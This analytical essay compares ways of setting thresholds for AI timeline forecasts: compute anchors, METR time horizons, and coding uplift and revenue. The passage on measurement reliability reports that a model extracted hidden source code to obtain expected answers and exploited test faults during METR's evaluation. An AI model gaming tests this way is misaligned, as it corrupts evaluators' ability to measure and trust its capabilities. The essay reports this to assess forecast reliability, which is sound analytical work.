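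To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average movement towards the right answer is a little less, about 1.76. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the amount of reading by a "slowdown" factor:

**tokens needed = 1.76 × slowdown ÷ excess loss**

The forecaster chooses a length of text that would show the model can do transformative work, finds the excess loss at which a judge would remain unsure over that length, and uses the scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach that loss.

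### A scientific paper as the test

Epoch AI takes scientific research as the transformative task. An average paper has 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens. Using that length and Epoch AI's central values for everything else, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text | 5,600 tokens | Average length of a scientific paper |
| Slowdown | 53 | Median from a poll of Epoch AI's staff |
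| Excess loss allowed | 1.76 × 53 ÷ 5,600 ≈ 0.017 | The formula above |
| Parameters | 3.6 × 10¹³ | Scaling law, with A = 306 and α = 0.34 |
| Training tokens | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ | Scaling law, with B = 411 and β = 0.28 |
| Training compute | 6 × parameters × tokens ≈ 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Standard estimate of training cost |

The table shows the combination of parameters and tokens that reaches the required loss with the least compute. The result assumes that developers use 2023 algorithms and can find that much suitable text.

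This calculation doesn't use the brain as a reference, but its result is extremely sensitive to the two inputs that no experiment has measured, the length and the slowdown. With these constants, the compute threshold rises with roughly the 6.5th power of the length, so doubling the length multiplies the threshold by about 90. A larger slowdown lowers the threshold, because a less perceptive judge is easier to fool.

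| Length (tokens) | Slowdown | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 53 | 10²⁸ |
| 5,600 | 53 | 9 × 10³⁰ |
| 21,000 | 53 | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 222,000 | 53 | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
| 5,600 | 290 | 10²⁶ |
| 5,600 | 10 | 5 × 10³⁵ |

All of these inputs are within the ranges Epoch AI considers plausible. Its 80% interval for the length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, almost four times the length of an average paper. It puts a 70% chance on a slowdown factor between about 10 and 290. The thresholds in the table range from the size of training runs developers have already done to about the size of Cotra's evolution anchor.

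If the two inputs vary independently, the 80% interval for the threshold is about 18 orders of magnitude wide before any adjustment. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's report for a distribution that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their method is simpler, but its unadjusted estimate is not much more precise.

They argue that experiments could narrow the range. Volunteers could reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for speed and accuracy. Comparing the volunteers with an ideal judge would give the slowdown. To learn what length to require, researchers could apply the method to games such as chess and Go and compare its predictions with the compute that programs actually needed. Being testable in this way is an advantage over the brain-based anchors, which make no predictions about intermediate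 milestones. But Epoch AI took its default values for the slowdown and the required length from internal polls.

### Why the result is an upper bound

The argument for an upper bound is that a model which experts can't tell from a human expert must be at least as competent as one. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify as a program. Most games end before then, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. But a program can also be excellent at Go without playing like a person, so imitation is sufficient for competence but not necessary, and developers may find a route that takes less compute.

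METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) lists four things that developers have scaled up: pretraining, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the compute a model uses when it runs. The Direct Approach covers only pretraining.

The bound is weaker in other respects. It extends the scaling law about seven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, and the law describes internet text rather than scientific writing. A judge who sees only the text may also be unable to tell invented results from real ones, so a model could pass the test by writing convincing papers without being able to run the experiments. Barnett and Besiroglu reduce this problem by allowing the judge unlimited time and any tools, but a judge with better tools has a smaller slowdown, which raises the threshold.

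Epoch AI adjusts the bound in two steps. It first lowers the probability of thresholds near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, because training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. Then, to turn the upper bound into something closer to a best guess, it multiplies each threshold's distance above 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. This second step lowers a threshold of 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹, and one of 5 × 10³⁴ to about 10³². Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, which explains why it lowers the thresholds but not why it uses five-sevenths.

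With default settings, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029, but its 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch AI presents these as the output of an extrapolation, not as its staff's overall view. It last made substantive changes to the inputs in October 2023, when it revised the growth rates for spending and algorithms, and disabled the interactive version in March 2024.

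### Davidson's automation gap

In the models described so far, AI has no effect on the economy or on research until compute crosses the threshold. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) instead models AI as gradually taking over cognitive tasks, each weighted by its economic value in 2020. Davidson mainly forecasts when AI could "readily" perform all of these tasks, meaning that firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training such AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and training AI able to perform 20% of the tasks would take 10³².

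The upper figure still comes from the brain. Davidson uses the same distribution of training requirements as Cotra. The lower figure depends on the gap of four orders of magnitude, for which Davidson combines several kinds of weak evidence:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
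- Data on people suggest that a brain 10% larger adds about 5 IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", as Davidson puts it, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, so this suggests two orders of magnitude.
- If training on short tasks is enough for the first 20% but the rest requires tasks lasting months, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.
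- Firms often have to reorganise a job before they can automate part of it. AI that is useful despite this may already be close to doing the whole job, which suggests a smaller gap.

Davidson considers anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Davidson calls the starting share of 20% "fairly arbitrary". A few one-off successes, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

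Partial automation brings the date forward by speeding up the trend. If AI does half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles as long as AI keeps up. The extra research leads to better chips and algorithms, which lead to more automation. Without this feedback, effective compute would, on a simple estimate, grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and cross the gap in 8 years. With the feedback and Davidson's best guesses for the other inputs, it takes about 5 years.

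Davidson's median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than the date Davidson gives for Cotra's model. Both models use the same distribution of training requirements, so the difference comes from their other assumptions. Davidson allows more spending on the largest training run, includes the speedup from AI, and lets developers use large amounts of run-time compute to automate tasks sooner.

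### GATE's training requirement

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), also uses a range of effective compute. The model starts with 10% of the economy's tasks automated, and that share stays the same until effective compute reaches the bottom of the range. The share then rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude of effective compute, reaching 100% at the top.

The default upper level, where automation is complete, is 10^36.5 FLOP, and users can choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI took both the default and the range from Cotra's report. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below the default upper level. A parameter called the FLOP gap fraction sets the lower level by specifying the share of this distance over which automation happens. With the default fraction of 0.55, automation happens over the last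 5.9 orders of magnitude, starting at about 10^30.6 FLOP. Each tenfold increase then automates another 15% of tasks, and half are automated at about 10^33.2 FLOP.

Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the model. At the default settings, the extra compute can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. A training run of 10³⁴ FLOP could be enough to automate everything, though running the model would take a lot of compute.

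Borrowing Cotra's figure causes two problems. The figure assumes the algorithms of 2020, but GATE measures efficiency from the start of 2025, and the explanation of the default mentions no correction. This makes GATE's threshold too high. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, the same requirement would be about two orders of magnitude lower in GATE's units. The threshold may also be too low in another respect, because Cotra estimated what it would take to train a model that transforms the economy, while GATE uses the estimate for AI that can do every task in the economy, without separating physical tasks from cognitive ones.

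GATE also uses a brain estimate to set the compute needed to run AI. It assumes that the hardest task needs 10²⁴ FLOP a year, which is Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, converted to a yearly total and raised by one to two orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for the gap fraction, and it derives the default partly from predictions that AI could automate many more tasks over the next decade. Training compute grows by about five orders of magnitude in a decade, which leads to a starting level of about 10^30.5 FLOP. The lower end of the range therefore already depends on a forecast date and a compute trend. If GATE then shows automation beginning to rise after about ten years of compute growth at the same rate, that result does not independently support the prediction.

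### METR's model without the brain

A February 2026 METR note by Thomas Kwa starts from the share of AI research and development that AI already does, instead of the brain-based figure. It reduces the AI Futures Project's model from 33 parameters to 8. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. Kwa assumes that the share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Raising it from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

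On that curve, going from 50% to 99% takes between 3 and 8.4 orders of magnitude. The median date for 99% is in 2032. Because the curve never reaches 100%, forecasters have to choose what share counts as arrival. Choosing 99.9% instead of 99% would add another 1.5 to 4.2 orders of magnitude.

| Model | Event | Compute for the event | Start of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI can do all cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ FLOP (2020 algorithms) | 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP |
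| *GATE* | AI can do all tasks in the economy | 10^36.5 FLOP | Share rises above 10% at 10^30.6 FLOP |
| METR | AI does 99% of AI research and development | 3 to 8.4 orders of magnitude above the 50% level | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |

Researchers can in principle measure today's automated share, which makes it a better starting point than the brain. But Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses", and the measured share depends on what counts as automated. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in six months. On Kwa's curve, that rise would take at least 2.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, but the initial growth rates in Kwa's model give only about 0.6 in six months. Either automation is spreading much faster than Kwa's model predicts, or the work that Claude leads is not the same as the work that AI can automate. The second is quite likely,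 since a company can change how it uses an AI model without training a better one.

### Whether a range is better than a point

AI can do some tasks long before others, so a range of thresholds describes automation more realistically than a single one. It also lets forecasters check a model before AI can do every task. If algorithmic progress has been tenfold a year since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has now reached Davidson's level for 20% of cognitive tasks, but if progress has been threefold, it is still about three orders of magnitude short. A careful estimate of how many tasks firms could now automate would therefore provide some evidence about the model, though it would test the assumed rate of algorithmic progress at the same time.

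The objection to a range is that it needs a second chosen number, which has even less evidence behind it than the first. The second number also affects the forecast date. If two forecasters agree that full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP but one thinks the range is wider, that forecaster expects AI to start helping with research earlier. Everything else equal, this gives an earlier date for full automation.

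Davidson's model also uses these two numbers to calculate the requirements for less than 20% automation, so a higher estimate for the hardest tasks can lower the estimate for easy ones. Suppose someone raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but keeps 20% automation at 10^32. The compute for 5% automation then falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, although nothing about the easy tasks has changed.

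I would still rather have the range for forecasting AI research, where partial automation can change the trend itself.

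## Task length as a threshold

The thresholds discussed so far are all amounts of compute, so the forecaster has to guess what an AI trained with that much compute could do. METR's time horizon instead measures what AI systems can already do by how long the same work would take a person. This makes the trend easier to measure, but forecasters still have to choose a threshold, and their choices have ranged from a few weeks to more than a century of work.

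### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. To measure how long each task takes a person, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that suits times differing by large multiples. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, because too few people succeeded or it had no usable timings.

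Each AI then attempts every task several times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

**probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon. Solving the formula for a probability of 80% gives a shorter horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

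A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than its 80% horizon. In March 2026, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.6. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The AI's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

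METR also counts only work that can't be split into independent pieces, so a set of a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### Time horizon and horizon length

METR's time horizon, which gets longer as AI improves, is easy to confuse with the horizon length in Cotra's report. Horizon length is the amount of experience a model needs in training before anyone can tell whether a change has helped, and a longer one makes the forecast date later.

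A model's horizon length and its time horizon can differ enormously. A model trained to predict the next word has a very short horizon length, yet it may complete tasks that take people hours. Long time horizons are therefore some evidence that training on short tasks is enough, as Cotra's short-horizon anchor assumes. The evidence is limited because developers now also train models on longer tasks.

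### The one-month threshold of 2025

In the March 2025 METR paper that introduced the measure, Thomas Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They set their threshold at one month of work, or 167 hours, which is a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. Extending the trend, they expected AI to reach that threshold between late 2028 and early 2031.

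"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" considers the effect of a tenfold error in its measurements. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so at seven months each it changes the forecast date by about two years. By the same arithmetic, raising the threshold from a one-month task horizon to a ten-month one adds about two years to the forecast, or less if the trend has sped up.

This robustness is an advantage over the brain-based thresholds, whose plausible values put the date decades apart. But the forecast is robust only to errors in the threshold's value. AI that reaches the one-month threshold can do month-long software tasks like METR's half the time, and a forecast of AGI, or even of automated coding, needs a further argument.

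### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In January it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026), but these were soon too few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), written after Cotra joined METR's staff, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May, METR began to warn that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

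METR replaced these figures on 20 November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

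The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer.

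This matters for the choice of threshold because AI may complete longer and longer checkable tasks without ever developing good judgment. To replace its researchers, an AI company needs AI that can choose a promising research direction, and no horizon threshold on METR's software tasks guarantees that ability. The problem is smaller for the Automated Coder, since tests can check much of a programmer's work, though not whether the program was worth writing.

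Other evidence suggests that horizons are far shorter on ordinary work, even inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. It compares these data with horizons on METR's scale, inferred from the same models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

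If real work lagged behind METR's tasks by a constant factor of 33, the delay would be five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the delay is longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a slower trend. But the size of the gap is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a work-week horizon can do a typical employee's week of work.

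### From a required horizon to effective compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the time horizon to work out how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In outline, the conversion goes like this:

1. Choose the horizon R that an Automated Coder would need, and take today's horizon H. The number of doublings between them is n = log₂(R ÷ H).
2. Estimate how much effective compute one doubling takes at present. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling takes 0.3 orders of magnitude.
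3. Decide whether later doublings will take more effective compute than this, less, or the same.
4. Add up the doublings to get the required growth in effective compute, and let the rest of the model work out when developers will achieve it.

If each doubling of the horizon required the same increase in effective compute, 12.6 doublings would require 3.8 orders of magnitude more of it. If effective compute kept growing by one order of magnitude a year, that would take 3.8 years, the same result as extending the horizon trend directly.

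The conversion is useful because effective compute may not keep growing at a constant rate, and a line drawn through past horizons can't account for a change in that rate. If developers run short of money or chips and effective compute grows half as fast, the same 3.8 orders of magnitude take 7.6 years. If AI speeds up AI research, they take less than 3.8 years.

### How long a horizon is enough

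Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a median requirement of about 125 to 130 years of human work. This figure makes more sense as a score on METR's scale than as the length of a real project, since few software projects need anything like that much unbroken effort from one person. An Automated Coder has to replace a company's entire programming staff, who know the code well and work towards goals that nobody has written down precisely. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier ones. An AI that could handle a few years of real work might therefore need a horizon many times longer on METR's tasks.

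Naam's figures indicate roughly how large this adjustment is. If horizons on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work, 125 years on METR's scale corresponds to just under four years at OpenAI. Nobody knows whether the ratio holds for tasks this long, so this shows only that Lifland's figure is less extreme than it looks.

Others argue that a horizon of weeks would be enough. Companies already divide large programs into pieces that one engineer can finish in days or weeks, and an AI could write down what the next copy needs to know. But if a project has ten pieces and the AI succeeds at each 80% of the time, all ten succeed only 11% of the time unless the AI notices and repairs its failures. Dividing a project sensibly also takes skill, and a bad early decision may not cause trouble for months.

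A threshold of about 40 years, the length of a working life, falls between the two. No programmer has more experience than a career provides, so an AI that could do anything a person can do in a whole career would seem to have everything an individual programmer has. But this threshold needs the same adjustment for METR's cleaner tasks, which would raise it well above 40 years.

Starting from a work week of 40 hours, and counting 2,000 hours to a year, these requirements give the following times to arrival:

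| Required 50% horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One year | 5.6 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| A working life (40 years) | 11.0 | 3.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 125 years | 12.6 | 3.8 years | 7.4 years |

At the current pace, AI reaches the one-month threshold in mid-2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast. The 125-year threshold is about 1,500 times as high, but AI reaches it only a little over three years later. Setting the threshold at 125 years instead of a working life delays the forecast by only about six months.

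The required success rate matters more than that. If the Automated Coder has to succeed 80% of the time, the forecast has to start from today's 80% horizon. If that horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, every row needs another 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the faster pace and almost two at the slower.

### Whether horizons must become infinite

The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Some forecasters think this can't continue, because a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite time horizon. If an AI is at least as good as people at tasks of every length, there is no length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon, so if developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings must become easier at some point.

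More intuitively, an AI has to learn to plan, test its work and recover from mistakes to go from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks. But an AI that can already manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one.

The argument assumes that people would succeed at very long tasks more than half the time. They may not, and METR measures a task's length from successful attempts, so a task can count as 100 years long even if most teams would fail at it. If people do usually fail at very long tasks, an AI exactly as good as people would have a finite horizon. A more serious limitation is that the argument doesn't show when doublings would become easier. That might happen only after the horizon has passed 125 years, which would be too late to affect the forecast.

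The AI Futures Model handles the question with a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. Call it r. Each doubling takes r times as much effective compute as the one before, so a value below 1 means that doublings get easier. If the first doubling takes c orders of magnitude, then n doublings take

**c × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)**

orders of magnitude, or simply c × n when r is exactly 1. With c at 0.3, and effective compute growing by one order of magnitude a year, the 12.6 doublings to a 125-year horizon work out as follows. The values of r are only for illustration.

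| r | Growth in effective compute needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (each doubling is 10% easier) | 2.2 orders of magnitude | 2.2 years |
| 1 (all doublings are equally hard) | 3.8 orders of magnitude | 3.8 years |
| 1.1 (each doubling is 10% harder) | 7.0 orders of magnitude | 7.0 years |

When r is 0.9, the horizon reaches 125 years and then becomes infinite only about ten months later, at the three-year mark. Raising the threshold from a century to infinity therefore shifts the forecast less than changing r from 0.9 to 1. According to METR's note on its simpler model, changing the parameter in the full model can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In the same note, Kwa doubts that time horizon is defined well enough to determine the parameter's value.

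Past data also don't settle whether doublings are getting easier. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would become infinite on a definite date. Since then the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6. Easier doublings could explain this, but so could faster growth in effective compute, or developers starting to train models on tasks like METR's. Part of the fall may also come from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

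### How far the measurements can be trusted

In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how much the horizons depend on the way researchers analyse the data. Barry focused on Opus 4.6, which was then close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. The last column of the table below converts the effects into time, assuming the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in the date |
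|---|---|---|
| Which tasks METR happened to include | Up to a factor of two either way | Up to 4 months either way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2 months later |
| Errors in the length of tasks | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | About 2 months later, possibly up to 5 |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | 3 months later |

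Improving a model's results can lower its estimated time horizon. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length, where there is little data to constrain it.

Task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

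In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how such errors would affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, which is equivalent to 1.2 doublings, or about four months on the trend. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. Testing for this would require data that METR has not published.

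Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. This is a worse problem than a noisy estimate, because a model that gets better at cheating could appear to improve at long tasks.

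Except for cheating, these errors move the forecast date by months, while the choice between a one-month and a 125-year threshold moves it by three years or more. Measuring today's horizon more accurately would therefore do little to narrow the forecast.

### Whether every doubling is the same step

Counting doublings of task length makes sense only if the doublings are comparable. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes a person adds the same amount to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which systems could do it, and inferred the shape of the relationship between length and difficulty from the data.

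Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so the new curve is nearly flat over this range. Outside it, difficulty rose about as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

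METR's chart still seems to be a good record of how fast AI has improved. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each system an ability score that isn't measured in hours, and after rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The difficulty is in reading the chart's vertical axis as hours, as a threshold of 167 hours or 125 years requires.

The longest of the 228 tasks take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond that length. If the curve flattens again, a modest improvement could take AI from a horizon of weeks to one of years. If it steepens, the same improvement might add less than a month. The AI Futures Model's parameter for the difficulty of doublings is in large part a guess about the shape of this curve. Testing that guess at the lengths Lifland has in mind would require measuring how long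 people take on tasks that no one could finish in a lifetime.

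## Coding uplift and revenue as thresholds

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, partly because the forecast date depends heavily on whether doublings get easier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or "whether any finite value would". They therefore added coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programming) and the leading AI developer's annual revenue. In their model, each measure gives a separate estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The overall forecast is a weighted mixture, with the most weight on uplift.

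### A three-parameter model of uplift

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus one. The simplest version of the model assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. It needs today's uplift U₀, the uplift U that marks an Automated Coder, and the doubling time D:

**months to arrival = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))**

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time, and counting from mid-August 2026, gives these dates:

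| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to arrival | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast, while lowering the present uplift from 2x to 1.04x adds about 23. An equal proportional change in uplift minus one shifts the date by the same amount at either level, so the difference comes from how unsure forecasters are about each. Uplift minus one varies by a factor of only 1.6 across the threshold range, but by a factor of 25 across the range for present uplift. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about today's level, whereas with time horizons forecasters could measure today's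 level fairly well but had little idea of the threshold.

The 32x comes from the project's full model, in which nobody sets the threshold directly. The forecasters enter today's uplift, its doubling time and an assumption about how the difficulty of coding tasks varies. The model then calculates when AI could do every task. Kokotajlo prefers 20x because the full model does not account for the possible use of AI on tasks that people do more efficiently.

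A reader commenting on the August post questions whether any speedup can show that a company could do without its programmers. Suppose that engineers now spend their time only on decisions that AI can't make, and that these used to take up 5% of their work. They could be 20 times as productive as before, but the company would still need them. Using 20x as the threshold therefore means assuming that AI could also do the remaining work, though less well. The true threshold could easily be higher than 32x, but Kokotajlo's trend would reach even 100x only a year after 20x.

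### Evidence on present uplift

The lowest estimates come from controlled studies. METR pays open-source developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they choose, and requires them to do half of the work without AI. According to the AI Futures Project, the study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The true figure is probably higher, because the study tends to miss the developers and tasks that AI helps most. METR (2026) reports that a growing share of developers don't want to do half their work without AI, which makes them harder to recruit. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

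Surveys of AI company staff give much higher figures. In September 2025, the median answer in an Anthropic survey of heavy users of its coding tool was 1.25x. In April 2026, when staff had the model Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was 4x. Uplift minus one had grown from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. The project's forecasters lengthen this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly out of deference to researchers who think growth has been slower.

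The forecasters accept that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the growth is real unless the bias has been increasing. This argument supports the doubling time more than the level of uplift. If staff always overstate uplift minus one by a factor of three, the doubling time is still correct, but the April figure should be 2x instead of 4x. The growth estimate also compares a median with a mean. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people answering such surveys are poorly calibrated.

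Data on output suggest an uplift somewhere in between. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the same figure implies an uplift above 2x from coding agents alone. Given all this, Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is reasonable, but so is anything from 1.5x to 4x, and varying the estimate across that range moves the date by about a year.

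### Revenue

A company's revenue is easier to measure than its coding uplift, but it is less informative about coding. The forecasters relate the leading developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. They extend this curve to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Because the curve relates revenue to capability rather than to time, the forecast date can change if data-centre construction slows or if AI speeds up research.

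In August the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the curve implied tenfold annual growth in revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown that fast for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

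The revenue threshold for an Automated Coder is a guess, but fast growth makes errors in it less important. Suppose one forecaster chooses $500 billion a year and another chooses $5 trillion. Their forecasts differ by 14 months if revenue grows sevenfold a year, and by 17 months if it grows fivefold. A more serious problem is that revenue depends on more than an AI's ability, including profit margins and how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers. A company could also build an Automated Coder and use it internally for months before selling it to anyone.

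### Whether agreement between the methods is evidence

Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give, so he was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave such similar ones, and he became slightly more confident in the forecast. A comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in 2025, also gave similar dates. By August 2026 progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in early 2028.

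In a footnote, the forecasters admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. Even without seeing the results, someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 and has to guess the leading company's revenue at that point will naturally think of a plausible revenue for 2028.

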